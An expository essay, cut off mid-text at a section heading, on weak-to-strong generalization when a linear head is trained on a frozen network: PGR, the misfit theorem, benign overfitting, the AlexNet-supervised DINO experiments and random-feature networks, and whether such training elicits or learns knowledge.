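# Elicitation and learning when weak supervision trains only a head on a frozen network

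## What it means to train only a head on a frozen network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to compute a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list that reaches the final layer is the network's *features*, or *representation*, for that input. The final layer, usually just a weighted sum, is the *head*. In *pretraining*, developers train the whole network on a broad task, such as predicting the next word across a large body of text. They can then adapt it to a narrower task by training all of its weights further, which is called *full fine-tuning*. Alternatively, they can *freeze* the network, holding its weights fixed, and train only a new head on top.

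Suppose the task is to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, and suppose the network computes only three features per review. A linear head then computes

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where x is the review, φ(x) is its feature vector, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a single number added at the end. With φ(x) = (2, 0, 1), w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and a score above zero counts as "favourable". Now suppose the label for this review is "unfavourable". Training shifts w and b until the score drops, while the vector (2, 0, 1) stays exactly what it was. It follows that two reviews with identical features will always get identical scores, whatever labels one trains on. Full fine-tuning removes that restriction, because φ itself depends on weights that now move, so the labels can pull the two reviews apart. The difference in scale is large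 too. A head on 4,096 features has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and the layers underneath may have billions.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, call a linear head trained on a frozen network a *linear probe*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Alain and Bengio as an early influential example. They trained separate linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers to measure what information could be extracted at each depth. In the experiments here, the head is both a measuring tool and the end product, and some of its training labels are wrong.

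### The weak-to-strong experiment

These experiments belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate their outputs, then training the models to produce more of the kind rated highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, pointed out that this works only while the raters can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, for example, a person may have no reliable way to judge whether the code is safe to run. To study this problem before it fully arrived, they proposed using a small model in place of the human and a much larger model in place of the system too capable for people to oversee reliably.

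1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the supervisor on examples it has never seen and record its predictions. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong. For their language tasks Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other, keeping related questions on the same side of the split.
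3. Train the large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
4. Train another copy of the large model in the same way on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The experimenters score all three models against correct answers on a separate test set. When the student scores better than its supervisor, they speak of weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure its size by the performance gap recovered:

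PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

In one of the paper's frozen-network experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. The student was a linear head on the frozen features of a larger network, which had been pretrained on unlabeled images with a method called DINO. (With many categories, the head has a separate w and b for each, and it picks the category with the highest score.) The head was trained on 40,000 images and tested on 10,000 others. AlexNet got 56.6% right, the student 64.2%, and the same kind of head trained on correct labels 74.9%. So PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.415.

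PGR's denominator depends on the student's own ceiling, so PGR measures how much the wrong labels hurt that student, not how accurate it is. When Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller DINO network, the student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows, which is too generous for a frozen network. A frozen network's ceiling is whatever a head can extract from the last layer's features, and on the paper's language tasks, heads trained on correct labels scored below fully fine-tuned networks. A PGR from a frozen network and one from a fine-tuned network therefore measure progress towards different targets.

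The set-up is still in use. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with two small open models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat reply people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They fine-tuned the student, but two of their methods also used the strong model's frozen features to decide which weak labels to trust. PGR evidently depends on the pair of models and the dataset. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and brought no statistically significant gain on a production model.

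### Elicitation or learning

It isn't obvious why a student trained to copy its supervisor should end up better than the supervisor. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum essay that shares the original paper's title, explains this informally by comparison with a student who can learn correctly from a textbook full of typos, because the typos fit no rule that the student would consider. In a related explanation, Burns and colleagues argued that a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows" and doesn't have to teach it anything new.

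Most of the paper's optimism about alignment depends on this distinction. If the model already has the knowledge, a supervisor who lacks it can still bring it out, just as a person with no medical training can get a diagnosis by asking a doctor the right question. If the labels have to supply the knowledge, a supervisor who lacks it seems unable to teach it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason the distinction matters. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a model's latent capability, including a dangerous one, whereas teaching a missing capability takes more information, in an amount that is easier to predict.

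Scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a model with a latent capability and a model with none can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the same point about fine-tuning in general. They count a gain as elicitation when training increases the frequency of behaviour the model could already produce within a realistic budget of attempts, and as creation when training makes new behaviour reachable.

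Freezing the network does not settle whether the weak labels elicit knowledge or teach it. The labels cannot alter φ, so a student that beats its supervisor must have drawn on features that were there before the labels arrived. But the labels do set w and b, so the head can also store information from them. In the DINO experiment, pretraining never showed the network a category name, and every rule that ties a region of feature space to the word "spaniel" came from training on AlexNet's labels. Burns and colleagues present the result as the elicitation of latent knowledge, but it could equally be described as the head learning a thousand categories from a weak supervisor, with good features making the learning easy.

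Does freezing the network separate elicitation from learning? And do findings from frozen networks still hold when training changes the features, as it usually does when developers fine-tune a model for use?

### Three things "the knowledge is in the features" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a concept to be "in" a network's features. It can mean that the concept is *expressible*, meaning that some choice of w and b computes it correctly. It can mean that the concept is *readable from few labels*, so that training finds such a w and b with little data. Or it can mean that the network *uses* the concept, so that altering that information inside the network would change its outputs.

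The difference is large in a toy network that takes any of 1,000 English words as input. Its feature vector for word number i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Its original task is to report how many letters the word has, which it can do with a head whose weights are the letter counts. Suppose a new concept, "this word entered English before 1600", is true of exactly half the words. A head with w set to 1 for the old words and 0 for the rest, and b = −0.5, gives every old word a score of +0.5 and every other word −0.5, so it expresses the concept perfectly.

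Now suppose the head has to learn the concept, starting from w = 0, with labels for 100 words. Each training step changes w in proportion to φ(x), so a label for word 37 moves only the 37th weight (and b). After training, the weights for the 900 unlabelled words are still zero, so the head gives all those words the same score, b, and gets about half of them right, no better than guessing. The concept is therefore expressible but not readable from few labels. The network doesn't use it either, because counting a word's letters doesn't involve the word's age. The same construction would fit any division of the 1,000 words, including one made by tossing a coin.

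Real features are far less degenerate than this, but probing researchers have faced the same problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorizing word identities. Researchers therefore introduced control tasks, in which they give word types random labels and measure how well the probe does on those. More generally, a linear head with more features than training examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples. Li and Liu face a parallel problem with language models, which assign some probability to a vast number of possible texts, so "the model could have produced this" is, strictly speaking, nearly always true. They instead consider what a model can produce within a finite budget. The corresponding test for features is whether a head can learn to read the labelling from them with few labelled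 examples.

Readability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the training procedure as well as the features. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested Llama 3 language models on a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of the relevant knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version, but did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion version. They trained small updates to the network as well as a head, so their results describe elicitation in general and not frozen features. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a proposal by Voita and Titov to measure the training data or probe complexity needed to reach a given accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself.

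A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the features and measures how much the network's performance on its main task changes.

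*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the same parts changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them.

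Language models show something similar with facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared facts that a model can recall with facts that a linear probe can read from its features. They replaced the answers in known relations, such as the continent a place is in, with arbitrary labels, so that every European place went with "crab". Then they fine-tuned all of the model's weights on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Across 70 relations, how well a probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning predicted success on the unseen examples, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. How well the model could recall the relation was less predictive. So a model may correctly answer that Munich is in Europe, which surely counts as using the fact, even if a probe can't read that fact well and the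 model generalizes poorly on a new task built on it.

Arguments about frozen networks tend to switch between the three meanings, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Burns and colleagues appeal to use when they remark that the model writes good code, so it must know what good code is. Their frozen-network experiments test something closer to readability, and do so with wrong labels. The theorems often assume only that the concept is expressible and that the student has unlimited data.

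### Why researchers freeze networks

The most ordinary reason to train only a head is speed. If φ never changes, researchers can compute each example's features once, store them, and train any number of heads on them. Burns and colleagues describe their frozen-network experiments as much faster and easier to run than fine-tuning. They used these experiments to try out ideas, including two methods that showed promise there before being tested with full fine-tuning.

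For the usual loss functions, a linear head's training error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution that a better starting point would have avoided, as it can in full fine-tuning. If two heads trained to the minimum make different predictions, the cause is in the features or the labels.

Training only a linear head also makes the mathematics manageable, because the average of two linear heads is itself a linear head. The set of functions the student can choose from is therefore convex, and training on squared error picks the function in that set closest to the weak labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to prove that, if some head can express the right answer, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the *misfit*, the disagreement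 with the weak labels that remains after training. Other theorists replace the pretrained network with one that has random, untrained weights, because they can calculate the statistics of its features.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, sort the theory into abstract frameworks that leave out the training process, analyses of linear or random-feature models, and a small recent group of analyses in which the features change. They suggest that the success of Burns and colleagues' frozen experiments may partly explain why so much of the early work kept the features fixed. Starting with fixed features for convenience is reasonable, but a fine-tuned student may not behave the same way.

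### Four positions

Researchers disagree about whether freezing the network isolates elicitation. Some hold that it does, because the labels affect only w and b, so training can only select among concepts the features already make available. Charikar and colleagues accordingly take a large misfit to mean that the supervisor elicits the strong model's knowledge well. Others hold that a head can also learn. They can point to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), where the features are random, so pretraining has put no knowledge there to elicit, yet the student's error still shrinks as the square of the supervisor's. Researchers also disagree about whether the findings carry over to full fine-tuning. Some treat frozen networks as a fair guide, as Burns and colleagues did when they saw qualitatively similar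 trends in both. Others, including Awano and Suzuki, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025) in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, hold that training the features is a different process with its own mechanisms, in which the student can acquire a feature it did not start with.

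## The case that frozen features limit training to selecting existing knowledge

A linear head can only compute w·φ(x) + b. If the network has d features, every function that training could produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same d functions φ1, …, φd, plus a constant. The set of all such sums is called the *span* of the features. Pretraining fixes the span before the supervisor produces any labels, so the labels can only select a function within it. For this reason, Awano and Suzuki, among others, describe the frozen-network results of Burns and colleagues as eliciting capabilities.

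Training the head uses only a small part of the information in the labels. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), each training step moves the weights w in proportion to the sum of (label − prediction) × φ(x) over the training examples. The labels therefore affect w only through the sum of label × φ(x), and they affect the bias b only through their own total. For a yes-or-no task on 768 features, this reduces 40,000 labels to 769 numbers. Two supervisors can disagree on thousands of examples and still train identical heads if those 769 numbers match. A pattern in the labels that is uncorrelated with every feature has no effect on the head, even if it would be obvious to a person looking at the inputs.

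Charikar and colleagues compare the situation to learning Italian. Someone who speaks several languages, such as Spanish and French, can put together what they need from those, while someone who speaks only English has much less to combine. On this view, training a head on a frozen network can recombine the network's existing knowledge but cannot add to it.

The span argument does not explain why a student should ever beat its supervisor, though. A student restricted to poor features could easily do worse. To guarantee improvement, one needs to know how the features relate to the truth and to the supervisor's errors.

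### The misfit theorem

The misfit result of Charikar and colleagues provides such a guarantee for tasks where the answer is a number and the loss is squared error. Write d(f, g) for the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. Let g be the truth, h the function that produces the weak labels, and s the student after training. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The set of functions that the head can produce is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
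- The truth g belongs to that set, so it is expressible.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels. In effect, the student has unlimited data.

Then

d(s, g) ≤ d(h, g) − d(s, h)

where the last term, d(s, h), is the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, which can be wrong in any way at all.

The proof treats training as a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

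1. Split the supervisor's error at the student. Since h − g = (h − s) + (s − g), squaring and averaging gives d(h, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, h) + 2A, where A is the average of (g − s)(s − h). The theorem follows if A is not negative.
2. Move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, to s + t(g − s). Both s and g are in the set, so by convexity this new function is too.
3. The new function's distance from the weak labels is d(s, h) + 2tA + t²d(s, g). The student was already the closest function to the weak labels, so this cannot be less than d(s, h). Hence 2tA + t²d(s, g) ≥ 0.
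4. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is 2A ≥ 0.

With an unrestricted linear head, the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving the set. The same argument then shows that A cannot be positive either, so A = 0 and the inequality becomes an equality. This equality is Pythagoras's theorem, with the supervisor's error as the squared hypotenuse. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit, which is consistent with the close match between gain and misfit that Charikar and colleagues saw in their synthetic tests.

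The theorem is appealing partly because measuring misfit doesn't require correct answers, only a comparison of the student's outputs with the labels it was trained on. If the assumptions hold, someone who can't check any of the answers can still calculate how much the student has improved on the supervisor, though not how good either is.

### What projection removes and what it leaves behind

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the functions φ1, φ2 and ψ are *orthonormal*, meaning that the square of each has an average of 1 and the product of any two different ones has an average of 0. The mean squared error between two weighted sums of these functions is then the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. The student's only features are φ1 and φ2.

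| | Coefficient of φ1 | Coefficient of φ2 | Coefficient of ψ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak labels | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3² + 2² = 13 |
| Student | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3² = 9 |

The head cannot produce ψ, so its closest approximation to the weak labels is 3φ1 + φ2. Its misfit is 2² = 4, and its error is 13 − 4 = 9, as the theorem requires.

The student improved only because its features lack ψ, which left it unable to copy one of the supervisor's mistakes. This makes it hard to call the improvement elicitation. The student's features do include φ2, and correct labels would have given φ2 a coefficient of 4. The weak labels gave it a coefficient of 1, and the student ended up with 1. Its knowledge of φ2 therefore added nothing beyond what the supervisor had already put in the labels.

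Projection removes errors that the features can't express, but it does not restore the part of the truth that the supervisor left out. If the features can fully express the weak labels, projection removes nothing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point out in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* that the student then reproduces its supervisor, with zero misfit and no guaranteed gain.

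Suppose the truth also includes 2χ, where χ is another function of the same kind that the student's features do not include. Even correct labels can then only train the head to 3φ1 + 4φ2, which leaves an error of 4. The supervisor's error rises from 13 to 17 and the student's from 9 to 13. PGR calculated from these errors is 4/13, or about 0.31, with or without 2χ, because the missing knowledge adds 4 to the errors of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. A frozen network can therefore lack an important part of the answer and still have a respectable PGR.

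Now suppose the supervisor's labels also include χ, so that they are 3φ1 + φ2 + 2ψ + 2χ and the supervisor's error is back to 13. Training discards both 2ψ and 2χ because the head can express neither, so the student is again 3φ1 + φ2, with an error of 13. The misfit is now 8 and the gain is zero. Every label carried information about χ that the student lacked, but training could not add it to the student. This is probably the best illustration of what the span argument gets right.

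### When the assumptions hold only roughly

Real features seldom express the truth exactly, and real students see a limited number of labels. Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. Let ε be the error of the best possible head, the one that unlimited correct labels would produce, and let n be the number of weak labels. If all the functions involved are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

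student error ≤ weak error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

where C measures how complex the set of heads is, and O(·) means "at most some constant times". The extra terms shrink slowly. Cutting the last two in half takes sixteen times as many labels, and an ε of 0.01 contributes a term proportional to 0.1.

The extra terms matter on real data. Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on predicting properties of molecules, with a frozen 12-layer network called MolBERT as the student and eight much smaller networks as supervisors. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the best student had an error of 1.07, although its weak error minus misfit was only 0.90. On a dataset about solubility in water, weak error minus misfit was −0.89, although squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The exact inequality fails on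 both datasets. Weak error minus misfit was still useful for choosing between students. The lowest value identified the best student on both, but on a third dataset it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84.

Classification also violates the convexity assumption. A classification head passes w·φ(x) + b through a squashing function to get a probability, and the average of two such functions usually doesn't have the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead trained a weighted average of k heads, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They also minimized the divergence from the student's outputs to the labels, as their theorem requires, which is the reverse of the direction used in cross-entropy training.

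Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100 on language and image datasets. As expected, students with a larger misfit had a lower test loss, but the misfit consistently exceeded the gain, although under the theorem it should be no larger, up to the error term. They attribute much of the discrepancy to the heads being unable to express the true function, since even heads trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they scored every model against the predictions of the best strong model, which a head can express by construction, gain and misfit matched much better.

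Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, criticize the earlier theorems for assuming convexity and expressibility and for leaving the extra error term vague. Their inequality needs neither assumption and gives the extra term explicitly. For squared loss, the term is twice the student's root-mean-square error times the root-mean-square distance between the student and the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

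The worked example shows how much this weakens the guarantee. With one fixed supervisor, the average supervisor is that supervisor, at a distance of 2 from the student, and the student's root-mean-square error is 3. The extra term is therefore 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and the inequality guarantees only that the student's error is at most 13 − 4 + 12 = 21, which would allow the student to be far worse than its supervisor. The extra term does become small when the student's outputs approach the average supervisor's, and Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one regression setting if the student is large enough. Unless the extra term is small, a large misfit does not show that the student improved. The strong version of the guarantee depends on the truth being in the features, which is what people who use it to argue for elicitation want to establish.

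### Features that favour the right direction

In the worked example, the head copied every coefficient it could express because it matched the weak labels as closely as it could on all possible inputs. That result depends on unlimited data. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a head with more features than training labels. This student can express all the supervisor's errors and fits every weak label exactly, including the wrong ones, yet it can still end up almost always right when its supervisor is barely better than chance.

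With more features than labels, many heads fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Which head that is depends on the scale of the features, because a small weight on a feature that varies a lot between inputs has a large effect on the output. The head therefore relies on high-variance features wherever they help fit the labels.

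Wu and Sahai model the features as independent Gaussian variables. A small group, the *favoured* features, have a much larger variance than the rest. The correct yes-or-no label is the sign of one of the favoured features. The supervisor sees a subset of the same features, but with a smaller gap in variance between the favoured ones and the others. It trains on n correctly labelled examples and then labels m = n^u new examples for the student, where u > 1.

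Three exponents describe the student's features: there are n^p of them, n^r are favoured, and the favoured ones together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The supervisor has its own versions of these, written with a subscript w. As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50% if

p_w + 1 < 2(q_w + r_w)

and the student's accuracy tends to 100% if

u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)).

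Roughly, the student needs more weak labels when the right direction is less prominent in the supervisor's features, and fewer when it is more prominent in the student's own features.

To get a sense of scale, take p = 3, q = 1 and r = 0.5 for the student, and p_w = 2, q_w = 1.2 and r_w = 0.5 for the supervisor. Both conditions then hold for any u above 1.2, within the limits on u that the theorem also imposes. At n = 100, the supervisor would have 10,000 features, of which 10 have about four times the variance of the others. The student would have a million features, of which 10 have about a thousand times the variance of the others. The threshold 100^1.2 is about 250 weak labels. (The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so these numbers are an illustration and not a prediction for n = 100.)

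On a new input, the student's score is a multiple of the true signal plus a multiple of independent noise. Wu and Sahai call these multiples *survival* and *contamination*. If the ratio of survival to contamination is R, the student's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(R)/π, which is 75% for R = 1 and about 97% for R = 10. Even nearly random weak labels correlate slightly with the truth, and because the true direction has a high variance, this correlation makes a comparatively large contribution to the student's score. To fit the wrong labels as well, the head spreads tiny weights over a huge number of low-variance features, whose contributions largely cancel on new inputs. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*, because the head fits the errors in its training data with little effect on its predictions elsewhere.

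This is a good reply to the worked example, because a student can improve even if it is able to express its supervisor's errors. It can amplify a faint correct signal relative to the errors because of a preference already built into its features. That fits the selection view well, since the labels only have to point roughly toward something that pretraining has already made prominent. Wu and Sahai also show that the effect disappears if the supervisor's features have the same three exponents as the student's, so a model cannot go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy by training on its own nearly random labels.

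However, the conditions are demanding. The truth has to lie exactly along a favoured direction. If it doesn't, Wu and Sahai expect accuracy to move between two intermediate levels instead of from 50% to 100%. Their proof also caps the number of weak labels. With many more labels than features, they expect the head to imitate the supervisor, as it does in the worked example. They also expect imitation if the supervisor's errors lie along directions of intermediate variance and the student is trained on enough labels. In their simulations, with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

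Most importantly, the theorem assumes that pretraining has made the right direction prominent. If pretraining had favoured a wrong direction that also appears in the supervisor's labels, the same mechanism would presumably amplify that direction instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks have helpful features.

### AlexNet supervising DINO features

In the best experiment on this point, Burns and colleagues trained heads on two frozen DINO networks using labels from AlexNet, which is 56.6% accurate. The smaller network, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The larger one, ViT-B/8, is a transformer, which processes an image as a grid of 8-by-8-pixel patches.

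| Frozen network | Features | Head trained on 40,000 AlexNet labels | Head trained on 40,000 correct labels | PGR | Head trained on all ImageNet training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 75.3% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 768 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% | 80.1% |

The feature counts and the last column come from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced DINO.

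This is the cleanest evidence for latent knowledge because DINO networks are pretrained without text or categories. Language models have a problem that Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. Their pretraining text is full of people answering questions, judging arguments and reviewing products, so it may already include plenty of correct supervision for the test task. The weak labels might then only need to indicate which task to perform. In DINO pretraining, two copies of a network process different crops of the same photograph, and training pushes one copy's output towards the other's. The second copy is a running average of the first, so it adds no outside knowledge, and anything the features contain about spaniels came from pictures alone.

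The ViT-B/8 student's lead of 7.6 percentage points over AlexNet presumably comes from what the network learned from those pictures. Burns and colleagues seem right to call this latent knowledge, at least in the sense that the features made the categories easy to separate.

One test in the DINO paper uses no trained head. It stores the features of every labelled training image and classifies a new image by a vote among the 20 stored images with the most similar features. With ViT-B/8 this reaches 77.4% accuracy, close to the 80.1% of a linear head. Photographs of the same category evidently lie near each other in feature space before anyone labels them.

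This also suggests how the student could beat its supervisor. The 40,000 training images include about 40 per category, and AlexNet labels about 23 of those correctly on average. If the other 17 labels are scattered over many categories, a head that has to give similar scores to similar features will tend to predict the majority label, which is the correct one. This wouldn't work where AlexNet consistently mistakes one breed for another, because the correct label would not be in the majority.

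However, the DINO networks in this experiment learned from ImageNet's training images, without the labels. People had collected those images to illustrate the same 1,000 categories, so the choice of images probably carried some information about which distinctions would matter for the task. Burns and colleagues trained and tested their heads on other images, from ImageNet's validation set, but these were collected in a similar way.

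Good features don't guarantee a gain, either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) again used AlexNet and the DINO ViT-B/8, but had AlexNet label photographs damaged in 19 ways. AlexNet had trained only on clean photographs. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than AlexNet. The misfit theorem rules this out in its idealized setting, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, though the experiment does not show which.

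Jeon and colleagues did better on other datasets by training the head on a weighted mix of several supervisors' labels and adjusting the mix during training. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any correct labels to identify it. So a frozen network can sometimes help select among supervisors as well as among concepts.

The AlexNet experiment doesn't show how much the head learned. An untrained head would pick the right category out of 1,000 about 0.1% of the time. Training on AlexNet's labels raised the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy to 64.2%, but PGR counts only the last 7.6 points of that rise. The head maps 768 features to 1,000 categories, so it has 769,000 parameters, all of which were trained on AlexNet's labels. Results for a single number of labels can't show how quickly the head learned the categories or how much information it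 needed from AlexNet.

The last column of the table also suggests that the 40,000-label ceilings fall well short of what a head can extract from these features. When the DINO researchers trained heads on the full set of correct labels, well over a million, accuracy was 5.2 points higher for ViT-B/8 than with 40,000 labels, and 11.6 points higher for ResNet-50. The comparison isn't exact, since they also trained on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images. With the higher ceilings, PGR drops from 0.58 to about 0.22 for ResNet-50 and from 0.42 to about 0.32 for ViT-B/8, which reverses their order. A supporter of the selection view can say that the information behind the extra accuracy was in the features all along and took more labels to find, but finding a rule from a million labelled examples can also fairly be called learning.

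The training procedure also affects the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues stopped after 5 passes through the data for ViT-B/8 and 20 for ResNet-50, which may have kept the heads from fitting more of AlexNet's mistakes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the ImageNet experiment, again with AlexNet as the supervisor and frozen DINO features, but used their average of 100 heads and reversed objective. Their ViT-B/8 student scored higher than 64.2%.

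## The case that a head on frozen features can also learn

Freezing a network fixes the span of its features, but that span may be very large. If a head can produce nearly any function of interest, training still has to find the right one from labelled examples, which is what people ordinarily call learning. Researchers have also shown that a head can beat its supervisor even when the features contain no knowledge.

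### How much a fixed set of features can express

If a network computes d features and its feature vectors are in *general position*, meaning roughly that no group of them lines up by coincidence, then for any d + 1 inputs and any yes-or-no labels, some linear head produces exactly those labels. For example, the DINO ViT-B/8 that AlexNet supervised has 768 features, so if 769 photographs were labeled by coin toss, some linear head would reproduce every label.

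With more inputs, the share of labellings that a head can fit drops quickly. For 1,538 photographs it is exactly half, and for 2,000 it is less than one in a trillion trillion. So a perfect fit to 769 labels is no evidence that the features have anything to do with the task, while a good fit to 40,000 is strong evidence. (Real features often cluster, in which case they aren't in general position and the counts are only a guide.)

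The count depends on the number of features, not their source, so random features do as well as pretrained ones. Random networks can also do more than memorize. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that, given a suitable prompt, a transformer with entirely random weights can reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts by averaging known answers and gives more weight to nearby examples. This network is untrained, so anything specific to the task must come from the prompt.

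*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the layers that turn symbols into vectors and vectors back into predictions, and left everything between them random. The networks solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly. Training the output layer alone was generally not enough, so a random network may contain what a task requires, without any training on that task, even when a head alone can't use it.

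None of this shows that a head learns, because a head can fit its training labels and still get new inputs wrong. Whether it gets them right depends on which functions the training procedure tends to produce.

### A network with nothing in it to elicit

The simplest network for studying this is a *random-feature network*,

f(x) = (1/√m) × (w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + w_mσ(u_m·x))

where σ, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The experimenter draws the vectors u₁, …, u_m at random, never changes them, and trains only the output weights w. This is a head on a frozen network that has had no pretraining. From here on, d is the number of coordinates in the input x, and m is the number of neurons, which is also the number of features.

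If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, any function of them splits into parts of different *degree*. Degree 1 covers weighted sums of the coordinates, degree 2 involves products of two coordinates, and so on. With d = 100, there are 100 independent functions of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and about 4.4 million of degree 4. Gradient descent on a wide ReLU network learns the low-degree parts first, and the time it needs to learn a part of degree k grows roughly as d^(k+1). ReLU features contain no odd degrees above 1, so degree 4 follows degree 2. This preference for simple functions comes from the shape of σ and the distribution of the inputs, and it contains no information about any particular task.

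Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, used a supervisor and a student that are both networks of this kind and differ only in width. They trained the supervisor on unlimited correct labels, so all of its error comes from having too few neurons. The student is much wider. Its head starts at zero and trains only on the supervisor's outputs.

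Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can be as low as about the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.49 with ReLU neurons, and to the power 2 in a linear version of the model. Errors here are scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's can be as low as about 0.001 with ReLU neurons.

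Oliveira and Paquette obtained the power 2 for ReLU as well. If the truth is a single function of degree k and the supervisor has m neurons, with m larger than d^k, then

supervisor error ≈ d^k / m

and the student's error is about the square of that. For d = 100, a degree-2 truth and 100,000 neurons, the supervisor's error is around 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 and the student's around 0.01. These are orders of magnitude only, since the formulas leave out constants and describe the limit of large d.

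Medvedev and colleagues' guarantee requires far wider supervisors, with about d⁴ neurons when the true function has degree 2, or 100 million when d = 100. But it holds for the actual random network, while Oliveira and Paquette have to assume that the ReLU features behave statistically like Gaussian variables with the same correlations. They also treat the student as infinitely wide. Their simulations, with d between 8 and 28, follow the formulas closely.

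A student this wide makes almost no error when trained on correct labels, so its PGR is about (0.1 − 0.01)/0.1 = 0.9, more than twice the ViT-B/8 student's. The two tasks are too different to compare the networks, but evidently a frozen network can reach a high PGR without any knowledge from pretraining.

### Why stopping early helps

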